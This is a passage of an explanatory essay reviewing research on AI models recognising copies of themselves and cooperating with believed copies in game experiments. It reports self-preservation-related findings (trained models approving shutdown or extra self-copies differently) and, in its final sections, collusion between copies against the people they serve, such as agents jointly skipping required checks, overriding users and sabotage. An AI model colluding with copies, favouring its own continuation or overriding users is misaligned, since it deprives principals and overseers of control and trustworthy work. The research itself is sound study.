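An agent that can act as well as read can also use the effects of its own actions as evidence. Suppose the two bracket agents post their offers to a shared log that doesn't show who wrote each line. The manufacturer's agent could put an odd reference number in its next offer and then look for the line that contains it. This would let the agent distinguish its own lines from its counterpart's. It wouldn't show whether the counterpart is a copy, because a copy's lines would count as someone else's, like the movements of Stoytchev's second robot arm.

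An agent can easily pick out its own messages if it keeps a record of what it wrote. In chat software, the "assistant" label normally serves as that record, and models can depend on it entirely. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical text in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the standing instructions, and asked 25 models who had written it. Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 when the text was in the assistant's turn and at most 0.07 when it was elsewhere. Seven of the 25 models recognised "their own" messages in this sense.

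All seven models had a distinct internal pattern for text in the assistant's turn. In six of them, Li and colleagues replaced a small part of this pattern with the values the same text produced in the user's turn. Those six models then almost never identified the text as their own. A test of whether a model can identify its own actions therefore has to ensure that the turn labels don't reveal which actions are its own.

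### The Mirror-Window Game

The Mirror-Window Game, designed in 2026, does this by putting the model's words and another source's words under the same label. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a single token of its choice, other than "1" or "2".
2. The software shows this token next to one from another source, both inside the assistant's turn. It labels them "Source 1" and "Source 2". The order is random but stays the same throughout the game.
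3. The model sees all the pairs so far. It can write another token or answer "1" or "2" to say which source it is. It gets one guess and must make it by the 20th turn.

The conversation history contains only the pairs, not the reasoning in which the model chose its word, so on the next turn the model doesn't know which of the two words it wrote. Timing can't help either, because both sources produce exactly one token each time the model does, which makes Watson's two probabilities 1.00 for both.

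The designers had two winning strategies in mind. In marking, the model writes something that only a player trying to be recognised would write, such as its own name or a nonsense string. In message passing, it spells out a message over several turns, for example "I'm", "the", "mirror". Both require the model to plan for a reader with the same weights but no memory of the plan. The player on turn 5 reads the words from turn 1 much as one copy would read another's.

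A third strategy would be closer to what infants do. If the other source is a list fixed in advance, it can't react to what appears on the screen. A player that always repeated Source 1's previous word would soon see one source doing this, and could conclude that this source was itself.

### Harder and harder opponents

The designers made the other source more and more like the player. Guessing would be right half the time.

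| The other source | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Lists that various models wrote when asked for tokens of their choice | Nearly perfect |
| Lists that Opus itself wrote when asked the same | Still nearly always right |
| Words Opus had written in earlier games, in random order | Succeeded |
| A live model continuing from a word similar to the player's first | Succeeded |
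| A live model that saw both lists and imitated the player's style | Succeeded |
| A live model whose list matched the player's except for the last one to three words | About chance |
| A live model, with Opus told that it was a copy | About chance |
| A live copy of Opus playing the same game | About chance |

Opus won the easier versions by relying on its word preferences. In one game, it wrote "Kaleidoscope", "Luminescence" and "Iridescent", while the other source produced "Cascade", "Harmony" and "Velvet". Opus picked the right source because the longer, more ornate words seemed more like its own. OpenAI's models lost their advantage when the other list came from the same model.

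Shuffled words from earlier games should have removed this clue, but Opus then noticed which list was coherent. The designers think that a player's later words pick up themes from the words already on the screen, while shuffled words don't. If so, Opus was benefiting from a weak form of contingency, because only its own source responded to what came before. Opus needed its reasoning to do this, and did badly without it once the words were this similar.

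Opus's performance also fell to chance when the designers told it that the live model was a copy. This may be because it reasonably stopped relying on style after learning that the other source had the same style. An agent that uses style to distinguish itself from others could therefore get worse at doing so after learning that it faces a copy.

### Why a live copy is nearly unbeatable

When the other source is a copy playing the same game, both players are trying to be recognised. If one writes "zxqv9" to mark itself, the other may write "quokka", and both then see two outputs that look like deliberate marks.

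Suppose both copies see the same screen and have no other information. They share a policy, so each answers "1" with the same probability p. The copy that is Source 1 is right with probability p and the copy that is Source 2 with probability 1 − p. Their average success rate is

(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2,

whatever strategy they use. Greater intelligence would not raise it.

The designers call this version extremely hard rather than impossible, because random sampling lets the copies write different words. But different words help only a player that has something its copy lacks, such as a note of what it wrote. With that note, the player could tell which words were its own the first time the two copies differed. We therefore learn little about Opus from its score against a live copy. The score is more useful for checking the game, since a result well above 50% would suggest that the software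 was giving away the answer.

The version with the nearly matching list is a fairer test because the other model didn't know about the game, so a player that marked itself clearly could have won.

### Marks that models make and then miss

GPT-5.4 produced what looked like deliberate marks, such as "zyzzyva", "zxqv9" and a picture of a mirror, in over 70% of its games. Its accuracy was at chance whether or not it used them.

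One game shows what went wrong. GPT-5.4 reasoned at the start that it should pick something it could recognise later, and wrote "sesquipedalian", "defenestration" and "zymoglyph". The other source produced "Serendipity", "Aurora" and "Zenith". GPT-5.4 then reasoned that if asked for a token, it would normally write something like "Nebula" or "Aurora", so it chose the wrong source. It should have considered what it would write to make its own tokens recognisable.

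Opus marked itself in fewer than 10% of games, and its marks did not reliably improve its accuracy. It used them more often in the harder versions, where it seemed to be right more often when it used one, but each version had only 4 to 19 marks. In one hard game, Opus correctly picked the source that had written "Testing" and "Mirror" because those words seemed to come from a player sending a signal. In another, it decided to make itself identifiable and wrote "Quizzaciously". On the next turn, it rejected the source that had written "Quizzaciously", partly because the word didn't seem to be real.

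These explanations are somewhat uncertain because neither company publishes its models' reasoning word for word. But the models failed whether or not the explanations are right. GPT-5.4 guessed no better than chance even though its marks were on the screen.

### A model of itself, or a feel for words?

The designers conclude that even the best models they tested fail the mirror test. They see hints of deliberate signalling in Opus but attribute most of its success to its sensitivity to language. No model tried message passing in any of the hundreds of games the designers read.

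Making a mark is weak evidence of a self-model, because a model may have learned that games about identification call for unusual words. Recognising the mark is better evidence, but it doesn't require privileged self-knowledge, because a person reading the same screen could also work out which source was trying to be noticed. The strongest evidence would be a model marking itself when its style no longer identifies it and then looking for a mark, without instructions to do either. Opus did this in a few games at most.

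Models can check a reply against what they had meant to write, as Llama did in the haggis experiment, but they mostly lose this ability in the Mirror-Window Game. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted a random word as its own answer if the researchers had activated the matching concept before the word appeared, but not after. In the game, a player no longer has the reasoning that led to its word, so it can only consider which word it would have chosen, and a copy would have chosen similarly.

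The Second Chance Game tests that kind of self-prediction more directly. A model learns that its last answer to a question was wrong and has to give a different one without seeing what it said. If it could predict its last answer perfectly, it would never repeat it. Newer and larger models are more likely to succeed, but the effect is modest compared with telling a model that its answer was lost.

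Newer models also tended to do better in the Mirror-Window Game, except for Google's. The newest models tested were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may play better.

### Looking for oneself in a mirror

Giving a model a simulated body brings the task closer to a baby watching its own legs. In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in a virtual room, where each controlled a coloured robot and saw through its first-person camera. An agent could learn its own colour only from an unlabelled mirror, and then had to walk to the matching one of three cubes. Each model made 21 attempts at each version of the task. The table shows the success rates of six of the models, in percent.

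| Model | Mirror | No mirror | Mirror, but wrong colour in the prompt | Mirror and other robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 52 | 14 | 67 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71 | 14 | 43 | 67 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 57 | 10 | 29 | 19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 52 | 19 | 52 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 38 | 38 | 71 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 10 | 0 | 24 | 33 |

Picking a cube at random would succeed 33% of the time. An agent can score low without choosing badly, because an attempt also failed if the agent had not decided after 100 steps. With the other robots present, for example, Ministral decided in only eight of its 21 attempts but was right in seven of those.

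Sonnet succeeded in 11 of 21 attempts (52%) without a mirror, although nothing in the room revealed its colour. Random choices would do at least this well about 6% of the time, so one such score among eight models is unremarkable. Sonnet also named a colour for its body in every attempt without a mirror, so its confident statements about itself were no evidence that it had seen anything.

A false statement could also override what an agent saw. When the prompt gave the wrong body colour, Sonnet's success rate dropped from 90% to 14%, even though the mirror came into view in every attempt. GPT-5.1 scored 52% with or without the false statement.

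The version with other robots is the closest to the infant experiments. One to six other robots moved around the room and appeared in the mirror, and some could be the same colour as the agent. The agent was supposed to identify its own reflection as the one that moved when it did. Every model saw the mirror in at least 86% of its attempts, but only three chose the right cube much more often than chance. Gemma 4 26B saw the mirror in 95% of attempts and succeeded in 19%.

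Even the three good scores don't establish that those models used contingency. At each step an agent received one image and a short text about the previous step, so to notice which reflection had moved, it would have had to compare the new image with its own written description of the last one. It might instead have picked the figure facing it from the middle of the mirror, or chosen the right cube after looking at another robot of the same colour. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with other robots around than alone, which is odd if telling the robots apart was the main difficulty. Ziliotto and colleagues recorded whether agents looked at the mirror before deciding, but not whether they moved in order to test a reflection.

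### Reaching for the reflection

*MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adapted the classic mark test, in which an experimenter secretly marks an animal's face and watches whether it uses a mirror to touch the mark. Each of the 18 models had to move a simulated hand to a mark on its own body that was visible in a mirror. The scene stayed the same while the instructions became less helpful.

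With a full explanation of the mirror and a template for reasoning about it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the mark in 50% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 44%. Without the template, the best result was 27%, from GPT-4.1. No model succeeded when the instructions no longer mentioned a mirror. Success stayed close to zero when the instructions also left out that the mark was on the agent's own body. People with the same view and controls always succeeded.

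Many of the failures came from treating the reflection as the real body. With full guidance, 67% of Sonnet 4.5's movements brought its hand closer to the mark. Without any mention of the mirror, only 27% did, compared with 49% for random movements. A model that was only confused should have done about as well as chance, so Sonnet was steering consistently, but often in the wrong direction. This fits Guo and colleagues' explanation that such models reach for the body in the mirror.

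Testing for contingency alone would not have corrected this mistake, because the hand and its reflection both move every time the agent acts, so both pass Watson's test. The agent also has to understand that one of them is an image.

The models in *MirrorBench* date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have similar trouble with their bodies. *HumanCLAW* (2026) reports that none of nine models perceived the body it was controlling. Their legs and feet hit something in 28% to 45% of steps, and poor body awareness contributed to 81% of failures in object-handling tasks. One agent knocked over a chair with its arm a few frames after the chair had been in plain view, and never registered the contact.

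The agents fail partly because they receive images and a text history but have no sense of touch or of where their limbs are. The babies in Bahrick and Watson's bib experiment could feel themselves kicking. An agent without such a sense would have to compare the images with a record of its commands, as Stoytchev's robot did, and these models did not do so on their own.

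## What do models do when they believe the counterpart is a copy?

In most experiments on how an agent treats a copy, researchers tell the agent what its counterpart is, so the results don't depend on whether it can detect a copy. These experiments show how a belief affects a model's behaviour, but not whether the model could have formed that belief by itself.

Many of them use the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players decide, at the same time and without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Kundu and colleagues used these payoffs:

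| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 points each | You get 0, the other player gets 3 |
| You defect | You get 3, the other player gets 0 | 1 point each |

You get 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models consistently defect in one-off games of this kind, whether or not they reason first.

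### The argument over playing a twin

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational player should act differently when both players know they are instances of the same model with the same prompt.

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it would cause. The two instances decide separately, so neither can change what the other does. Defecting gets the agent 3 points instead of 2 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects, so on this view the agent should defect either way. Two causal reasoners end up with only 1 point each, but by the theory's standard neither made a mistake, because either would have got 0 by cooperating alone. The philosopher David Lewis argued for defection in 1979.

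Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by the outcome it would expect on learning that it had taken that action. Twins with the same instructions nearly always make the same choice, so one rarely gets 3 points while the other gets 0. In effect, they are choosing between 2 points each and 1 point each. Douglas Hofstadter gave an early version of this argument in 1983 and called it superrationality. He argued that rational players in identical positions will reach the same answer, so each should pick the answer that is best if everyone picks it.

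The Smoking Lesion is a well-known objection to evidential reasoning. In this thought experiment, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, so it seems that people who enjoy smoking should quit if they reason evidentially, even though quitting can't remove the lesion. Cooperating because it is evidence that one's twin will cooperate looks like the same error.

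Supporters of cooperation can answer that the twin runs the agent's reasoning, whereas the lesion doesn't run the smoker's. Functional decision theory builds on this difference. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the procedure that both players follow. The theory recommends cooperating with a twin and smoking in the lesion case.

### How similar does the counterpart have to be?

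Real counterparts are rarely perfect twins, so an agent that accepts the case for cooperating needs to know how much similarity is enough. Suppose that both players are cooperating and getting 2 points each. You consider defecting, and you believe that your counterpart would switch with you with probability b and otherwise carry on cooperating. Defecting would then earn you

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b.

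Cooperation holds if 2 ≥ 3 − 2b, so b must be at least 1/2. The threshold is the same starting from mutual defection, because switching to cooperation would earn you 2b, which is more than 1 only if b is above 1/2.

Kundu and colleagues generalise this into what they call a similarity equilibrium. In this equilibrium, all players use the same strategy, and none can gain by switching, even allowing for the chance b that each of the others switches too. If b is 0, this is the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. If b is 1, all players switch together, so they settle on the best strategy they could share.

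The threshold depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation earns each player 10 points, a lone defector gets 11 and the other payoffs stay the same, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 10 ≥ b + 11(1 − b), so b only has to be at least 10%.

Two agents can agree every time even when b is 0. For example, two programs that always defect will always match, but if one were changed to cooperate, the other would still defect. An agent therefore can't infer b from a record of matching answers. It also can't assume that b is close to 1 for every copy, because copies can have different prompts. If the manufacturer's agent decided to be frank about its delivery deadlines, the wholesaler's agent might still follow a prompt that tells it to bluff.

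### Why one choice can be evidence of another

Language models sample their answers, which complicates the argument. Two instances with the same prompt share a probability of cooperating, p, but each draws its own answer. Each can expect

2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p points,

so the best policy for them to share is to cooperate every time. But an instance that already knew its own p would learn nothing about its copy from the answer it happened to draw.

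The theory of Meulemans and colleagues avoids this problem because its agents are uncertain about their own policies. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its policy is to cooperate 90% of the time or 10% of the time. If it chooses to cooperate, the 90% policy becomes more likely, and the agent should expect its copy to cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If it chooses to defect, that probability is 18%. Cooperating is then worth an expected 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 points, compared with 3 × 0.18 + 1 × 0.82 = 1.36 for defecting.

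The difference between 82% and 18% is 64 percentage points. It plays the same role as b and is above the threshold of one half. For an agent that knew its policy exactly, the difference would be zero and defecting would have the higher payoff.

Similarity can also support cooperation without any evidential reasoning. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, studies games in which each player submits a policy, and each policy receives a measure of how different the two are before it acts. Submitting a more hostile policy changes the measure that the opponent's policy receives, which may cause that policy to defect. Because a player's choice of policy has this causal effect, even a causal reasoner can have grounds to submit a cooperative one. This works only if the players can't fake the measure.

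### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues asked nine language models to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and maximise their own points. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X running from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They chose these scores rather than measuring similarity, and each model answered ten times at each score. The prompt defined similarity as how alike the two agents were in reasoning and reaching conclusions about the same problem, and it stated that the other agent had the same information. An earlier version described the similarity only as "you are X% similar to your opponent", which the models interpreted in at least three incompatible ways.

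| Model | Cooperation as the score rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From never to always, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From never to always, more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rose to 70% at a score of 80%, then fell to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, with a slow rise |

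When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The six models that ended up always cooperating began doing so at similarity scores between 60% and 80%.

Some of this spread may come from what the models assumed the other agent would do when it didn't match them. Most often, they assumed it would defect. Cooperating then earns 2s points at a similarity of s, and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. A few answers assumed instead that the other agent would do the opposite of whatever the model did. Cooperating still earns 2s, but defecting earns s + 3(1 − s), so cooperating is better only when s is above 75%. The lowest similarity scores tested above these thresholds were 60% and 80%.

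In one answer at 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the second calculation, found that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4, and cooperated. At 100%, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini both reasoned that defection was the dominant choice, that the other agent would see this too, and that both agents would therefore defect. Both models used the similarity to predict that the other agent would defect as they did, but their reasoning left out the possibility that it would also cooperate if they did.

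Haiku's drop in cooperation at high scores seems to depend on the prompt's wording. The drop disappeared when the prompt named a test as the source of the score, and Haiku then cooperated more as the score rose. When the prompt described the agents as some percentage "different" or "dissimilar" instead of similar, Haiku always defected. Gemma's behaviour also depended on the wording. It cooperated with an agent described as 80% similar, but not with one described as 20% different.

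Other changes had the effects the formula predicts. Multiplying all the payoffs by three or ten, which leaves the threshold at 50%, made little difference. Raising the benefits of cooperation lowers the threshold to 20% or 10%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the score reached 10% to 30%. With more reasoning, Gemini's switch to cooperation became sharper and moved to about 50%.

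Models generally cooperated less in games with three players. In the version Kundu and colleagues used, the formula still gives a threshold of 50%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. Only Gemini still cooperated at high rates, starting at a score of 60%.

The models mostly seem to cooperate out of self-interest. When another model searched their written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification, it found that maximising one's own points was important in every model and at every score. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers, while concern for the players' combined total was mostly absent. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its choice, but the models' response to higher payoffs also suggests self-interest.

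### Trusting scores that mean nothing

A similarity score should matter only if it is evidence of how the other agent will choose. Kundu and colleagues tested whether five models understand this by telling them where the score supposedly came from. The sources included exam questions, moral dilemmas, a personality test and a survey of everyday interests, such as driving a bus. In the prompt, the researchers encouraged the models to consider whether the source was relevant, but the source hardly affected their cooperation.

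Two of the sources were sequences of coin tosses and die rolls that a program had generated and assigned to the agents. Gemini and Haiku cooperated when scores were high, even when the scores were based on these sequences. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the sequences as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. People may make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

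The researchers also let models judge the similarity themselves. A model read another model's answers and reasoning on a set of questions, without seeing its own answers, and gave a similarity score that both agents later received in the game. The scores depended more on the judging model than on the model being judged.

The effect was largest for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which the models often gave different answers. When the similarity score was the share of matching answers, the models almost always defected and earned an average of 1.02 points. When they judged the similarity themselves, they rated it much higher and earned 1.62. Their ratings dropped if they saw only the answers, so seeing the reasoning probably made other models seem more similar.

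Deciding this way is unsafe despite the higher average. If Gemini cooperated with GPT-5.4 mini because of a high similarity score, Gemini would get 0 points and GPT-5.4 mini would get 3. A company could also exploit trust in these scores by giving its agent a false one to show to others.

### Naming the opponent

Long and Teplica gave models only a name, without a score. In the two-player version of their shared-pot game, each player receives 10 points per round for 20 rounds. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally. Each point contributed therefore returns 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2 points. But if both players contribute everything, each gets 16 points per round instead of 10.

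If the game lasted a single round, contributing would be worthwhile whenever 0.8 + 0.8b ≥ 1, which requires b to be at least 25%. A selfish evidential reasoner should therefore contribute more after learning that its opponent is a copy. A player that cares about the collective should contribute everything whether or not its opponent is a copy.

The table gives the average change in a model's contribution, in points per round, when the prompt named the opponent as the model itself instead of "another AI agent". Both players in each pair had the same goal.

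| Model | Collective goal, original prompts | Collective goal, reworded prompts | Selfish goal, original prompts | Selfish goal, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

With the original prompts, selfish models contributed more when playing a supposed copy, as evidential reasoning predicts. But models with a collective goal contributed less, which evidential reasoning doesn't explain. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have become wary of exploitation. The models rarely wrote anything about playing against themselves, so there is little evidence for this or any other explanation.

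In a second study with reworded prompts, the effects mostly shrank, and some changed direction. The new prompts also no longer asked the models for their reasoning or reminded them of the rules and their opponent every round, so it isn't clear which change mattered. The reminders may have contributed to the original effects. In one game with the original prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 complained about "the SEVENTH reminder", and it made such remarks only when the prompt named the opponent.

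The name was also false in both studies, since GPT-4o actually played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama against Qwen. Over 20 rounds, each model was responding to a partner that behaved differently from it and whose prompt had also changed. The first round avoids this problem because the models had not yet seen each other play. With the original prompts, naming the opponent changed the first-round contribution of every model except Llama by two or three points, so the name itself had an effect.

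In a third study, each model played against three real copies of itself, so the name it was given for the other players was true. Claude Sonnet 4 with a collective goal contributed up to about 2.5 points more when it was given the name, whereas in the two-player games it had contributed slightly less. Qwen with a selfish goal also contributed up to 2.5 points more, while GPT-4o showed no significant change. Sonnet's response was reversed from the start of the game, and a model can't check the name before the first round, so the name's accuracy can't explain the reversal. The larger number of players may be the reason.

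### Is it the identity or the correlation that matters?

A model that learns its opponent is a copy also learns that the opponent will probably decide the same way. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos separated the effect of the opponent's identity from that of the expected correlation, using seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, so they were responding to the expected correlation rather than to meeting a copy.

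This may help explain why a name's effects are so unstable. With a name, the model has to infer that the other player will choose as it does, while a similarity score gives it that information directly.

The same study found that an identical instruction to be rational had opposite effects on different model families. A company that tells its agent to "act rationally" towards a copy therefore can't assume it knows in which direction the agent's behavior will change.

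An agent might also cooperate because it counts the copy's points as its own. The two players' combined total is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating adds one point to the total whatever the other player does, so an agent trying to maximize this total would cooperate even if it reasoned causally and expected its copy to defect.

Hao and Ho found that models almost never refer to an identical deployment as themselves, so models don't seem to think of copies this way by default. They evidently don't need that belief to cooperate with a copy, since most models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment cooperated with a sufficiently similar agent simply to gain points.

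Training can change the belief, and some of a model's other choices change with it. Hao and Ho asked models whether to approve a plan to shut them down and hand their work to another deployment. The original models approved 47% of the time if the replacement was identical to them and 58% if it was unrelated. Versions trained to identify with their weights, model family, goals or preferences approved an identical replacement 74% to 95% of the time, but an unrelated one 13% to 52%. They were also about three times as likely as the original models to approve making an extra copy of themselves that served no purpose.

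The trained models answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho did not test whether the models would give up points for a copy. But the training examples only stated what "I" refers to, without giving any preferences or instructions about what to do. A developer could therefore change how a model treats its copies without intending to.

### Inferring similarity from past behaviour

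Outside an experiment, an agent would usually have to judge how similar its counterpart is. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, studied agents that can do this. As in the earlier theory, their agents plan by predicting both their own actions and what they will observe, but they run on language models or similar systems. In simple social dilemmas, the agents consistently settled on stable cooperation, where classical game theory predicts mutual defection. The researchers explain that each agent infers from past behaviour that its partner is similar, and then reasons evidentially.

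Kundu and colleagues showed some agents their earlier rounds with the same partner, and the others how they and their partner had each played against the same scripted opponents.

Cooperation after earlier rounds with the same partner is weaker evidence that agents are responding to similarity, because players who meet repeatedly have other reasons to cooperate. An agent may have learned that its partner rewards cooperation and punishes defection. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, likewise report that agents can reach cooperation by inferring from past play what kind of co-player they face.

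Having both agents play against the same scripted opponents is a cleaner test, because neither agent can reward or punish the other and each responds separately to the same situations, as when two agents each name a metal before comparing answers. A different model with similar habits could also match well, but this isn't a problem if correlation is what matters, because such a model may be as safe to cooperate with as a copy.

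### Training can change how a model treats its twin

Models' stated views on decision theory mostly favour cooperating with a twin. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* tested models from early 2026 on the Smoking Lesion and Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a smaller, visible sum behind. Causal reasoning favours taking both sums, because the closed box is already full or empty. The models took only the closed box, and in the Smoking Lesion they chose to smoke. Functional decision theory recommends this combination.

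Further training can shift these views. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, one of the six models that cooperated at high similarity scores, on 32 versions of the dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 1 point each and mutual defection nothing, while a lone defector gained 2 points and the player it exploited lost 1. In one version, two vendors chose whether to hold or slash their prices, and the prompt said that the other vendor was an instance with the same weights reading the same sheet. At the start of training, Kimi argued back and forth at length and decided to hold. (Cooperation between vendors can of course be bad for their customers.)

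Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The training scored each answer by how many points it would earn on average against the other 15, and reinforced answers that scored above the group's average. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, a cooperating answer meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, so it scores (7 × 1 − 8 × 1)/15 = −0.07. A defecting answer meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, so it scores (8 × 2)/15 = 1.07. The training therefore reinforces defection. The argument for cooperation instead considers what happens when all the copies change together, in which case all 16 answers would score 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected.

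The effect spread beyond the game. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. Of its answers to 130 questions about decision theory, 24 switched from evidential to causal and two switched the other way. In 20 attempts before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational. After training, it agreed in 18 of 20.

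The researchers chose a simple set-up to make the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies train their models on games this close to the twin dilemma. Training in which many agents interact may create a weaker pressure in the same direction, but the researchers have no good estimate of how strong it is.

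## Does recognising a copy lead to collusion?

Cooperation between copies is often harmless or useful. It becomes collusion when the agents benefit, or raise their task scores, against the interests of the people they work for. The argument that recognition leads to collusion has four steps:

1. An agent infers that its counterpart has the same policy.
2. It therefore expects the counterpart to choose as it does.
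3. It finds a joint action that would benefit both agents but that the people they work for would reject.
4. It takes that action and relies on the copy to do the same.

### Where the argument can break

The two bracket agents would have little to collude over even if they recognised each other, as long as each cares only about its own company's price. Their limits are 30 cents apart, or $3,000 on the whole order, and the wholesaler loses whatever the manufacturer saves.

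Now suppose that both companies score their agents on how many deals they close, and that each agent must check the other company's documents before signing. If both agents skip the checks, both close the deal, and both companies take on a risk they wanted to avoid. Say an agent gains 1 point if both skip, loses 3 if it skips alone and the other agent reports it, and gets 0 if it does its checks. If it expects the other agent to skip with probability m, skipping is worth

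m × 1 − (1 − m) × 3 = 4m − 3 points,

so it pays only if m is above 75%.

An agent inclined to skip the checks can expect the same of a copy, which raises m. But an agent that intends to do the checks should expect a copy to do them too, so recognition would make skipping less attractive. Recognition therefore helps two badly aligned copies collude but gives well-aligned copies no reason to. It is also weaker evidence of what the counterpart will do if their prompts differ, for example because the wholesaler's prompt insists on the checks and the manufacturer's hardly mentions them.

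There is little evidence that models can recognise a copy, since they rarely do so unless someone tells them or gives them labelled examples. There is better evidence that they would cooperate with an agent they believed was similar. Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated with a supposedly similar agent, and some did so even when the similarity scores were meaningless. A false belief that another agent is similar could therefore have the same effect as recognising a copy. But nobody outside the game lost anything when those models cooperated, so the experiment doesn't show that they would act against their users.

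Agents that serve different users may also fail to cooperate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated four everyday situations in which several people's agents shared a resource, such as the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as the teams grew, and some overrode other users' requests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures and sabotage as well as collusion among groups of Claude agents, so agents from the same model family don't always work together.

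Training a model to identify with something its copies can share, such as its weights or goals, might give the copies a common interest. Hao and Ho found that models trained this way, when given control over a successor, tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

### The programs that won by recognising each other

In 2004, a team of programs won a Prisoner's Dilemma competition by recognising each other. The competition recreated two tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs played the game repeatedly against each other. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, had won both. The new competition added noise, which sometimes reversed a move, and let researchers enter more than one program. The University of Southampton (2004) said its winning agents could "recognise and collude with one another despite the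 noise".

*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains how the programs did this. They couldn't exchange messages, so each one opened every game with a code, a fixed sequence of moves that it played whatever its opponent did. It then compared the opponent's opening moves with the codes it had stored. One program in each team was the leader and had its own code, and the others helped it win.

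| | Against an ordinary member | Against a leader | Against anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary member | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| A leader | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates twice, then plays tit-for-tat |

Each player got 3 points per round if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got none, so a leader could score 5 points a round by defecting while its team members cooperated.

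Noise made recognition harder. If one move in ten goes wrong, two programs with a three-move code get both openings through intact only 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time. The Southampton team therefore used an error-correcting code, which spread four moves' worth of information over seven moves so that the receiver could repair one mistake. A seven-move opening has at most one mistake with probability

0.9⁷ + 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶ = 0.85,

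and both openings do with probability 0.85², or 72%. The code also made false recognition less likely. With two codes in use, a random opening would match one of them 2 times in 8 with three moves of information and 2 times in 16 with four.

Southampton entered four teams of 28 programs, and its entries took the top three places. The winner, a leader that played tit-for-tat against strangers, scored 13% more than the second-placed competing player, according to Rogers and colleagues. The team also won the noisy tournament in 2005 using a 15-move code, although the rules that year allowed only 20 programs per institution.

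In the researchers' simulations, one leader and four team members played 18 other programs. With its team's help, the leader scored 22% more than an ordinary tit-for-tat player in the same tournament, even though both treated strangers in much the same way.

However, these programs recognised a password rather than a shared policy. Leaders and ordinary members followed different rules, and a rival that learned the password could have passed as a teammate. To guard against this, members kept checking that a supposed teammate behaved as expected, and started defecting if it didn't. The programs were also doing what their designers wanted, at the expense of the other entrants, so they weren't colluding against their designers.

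### Recognition, communication and shared habits

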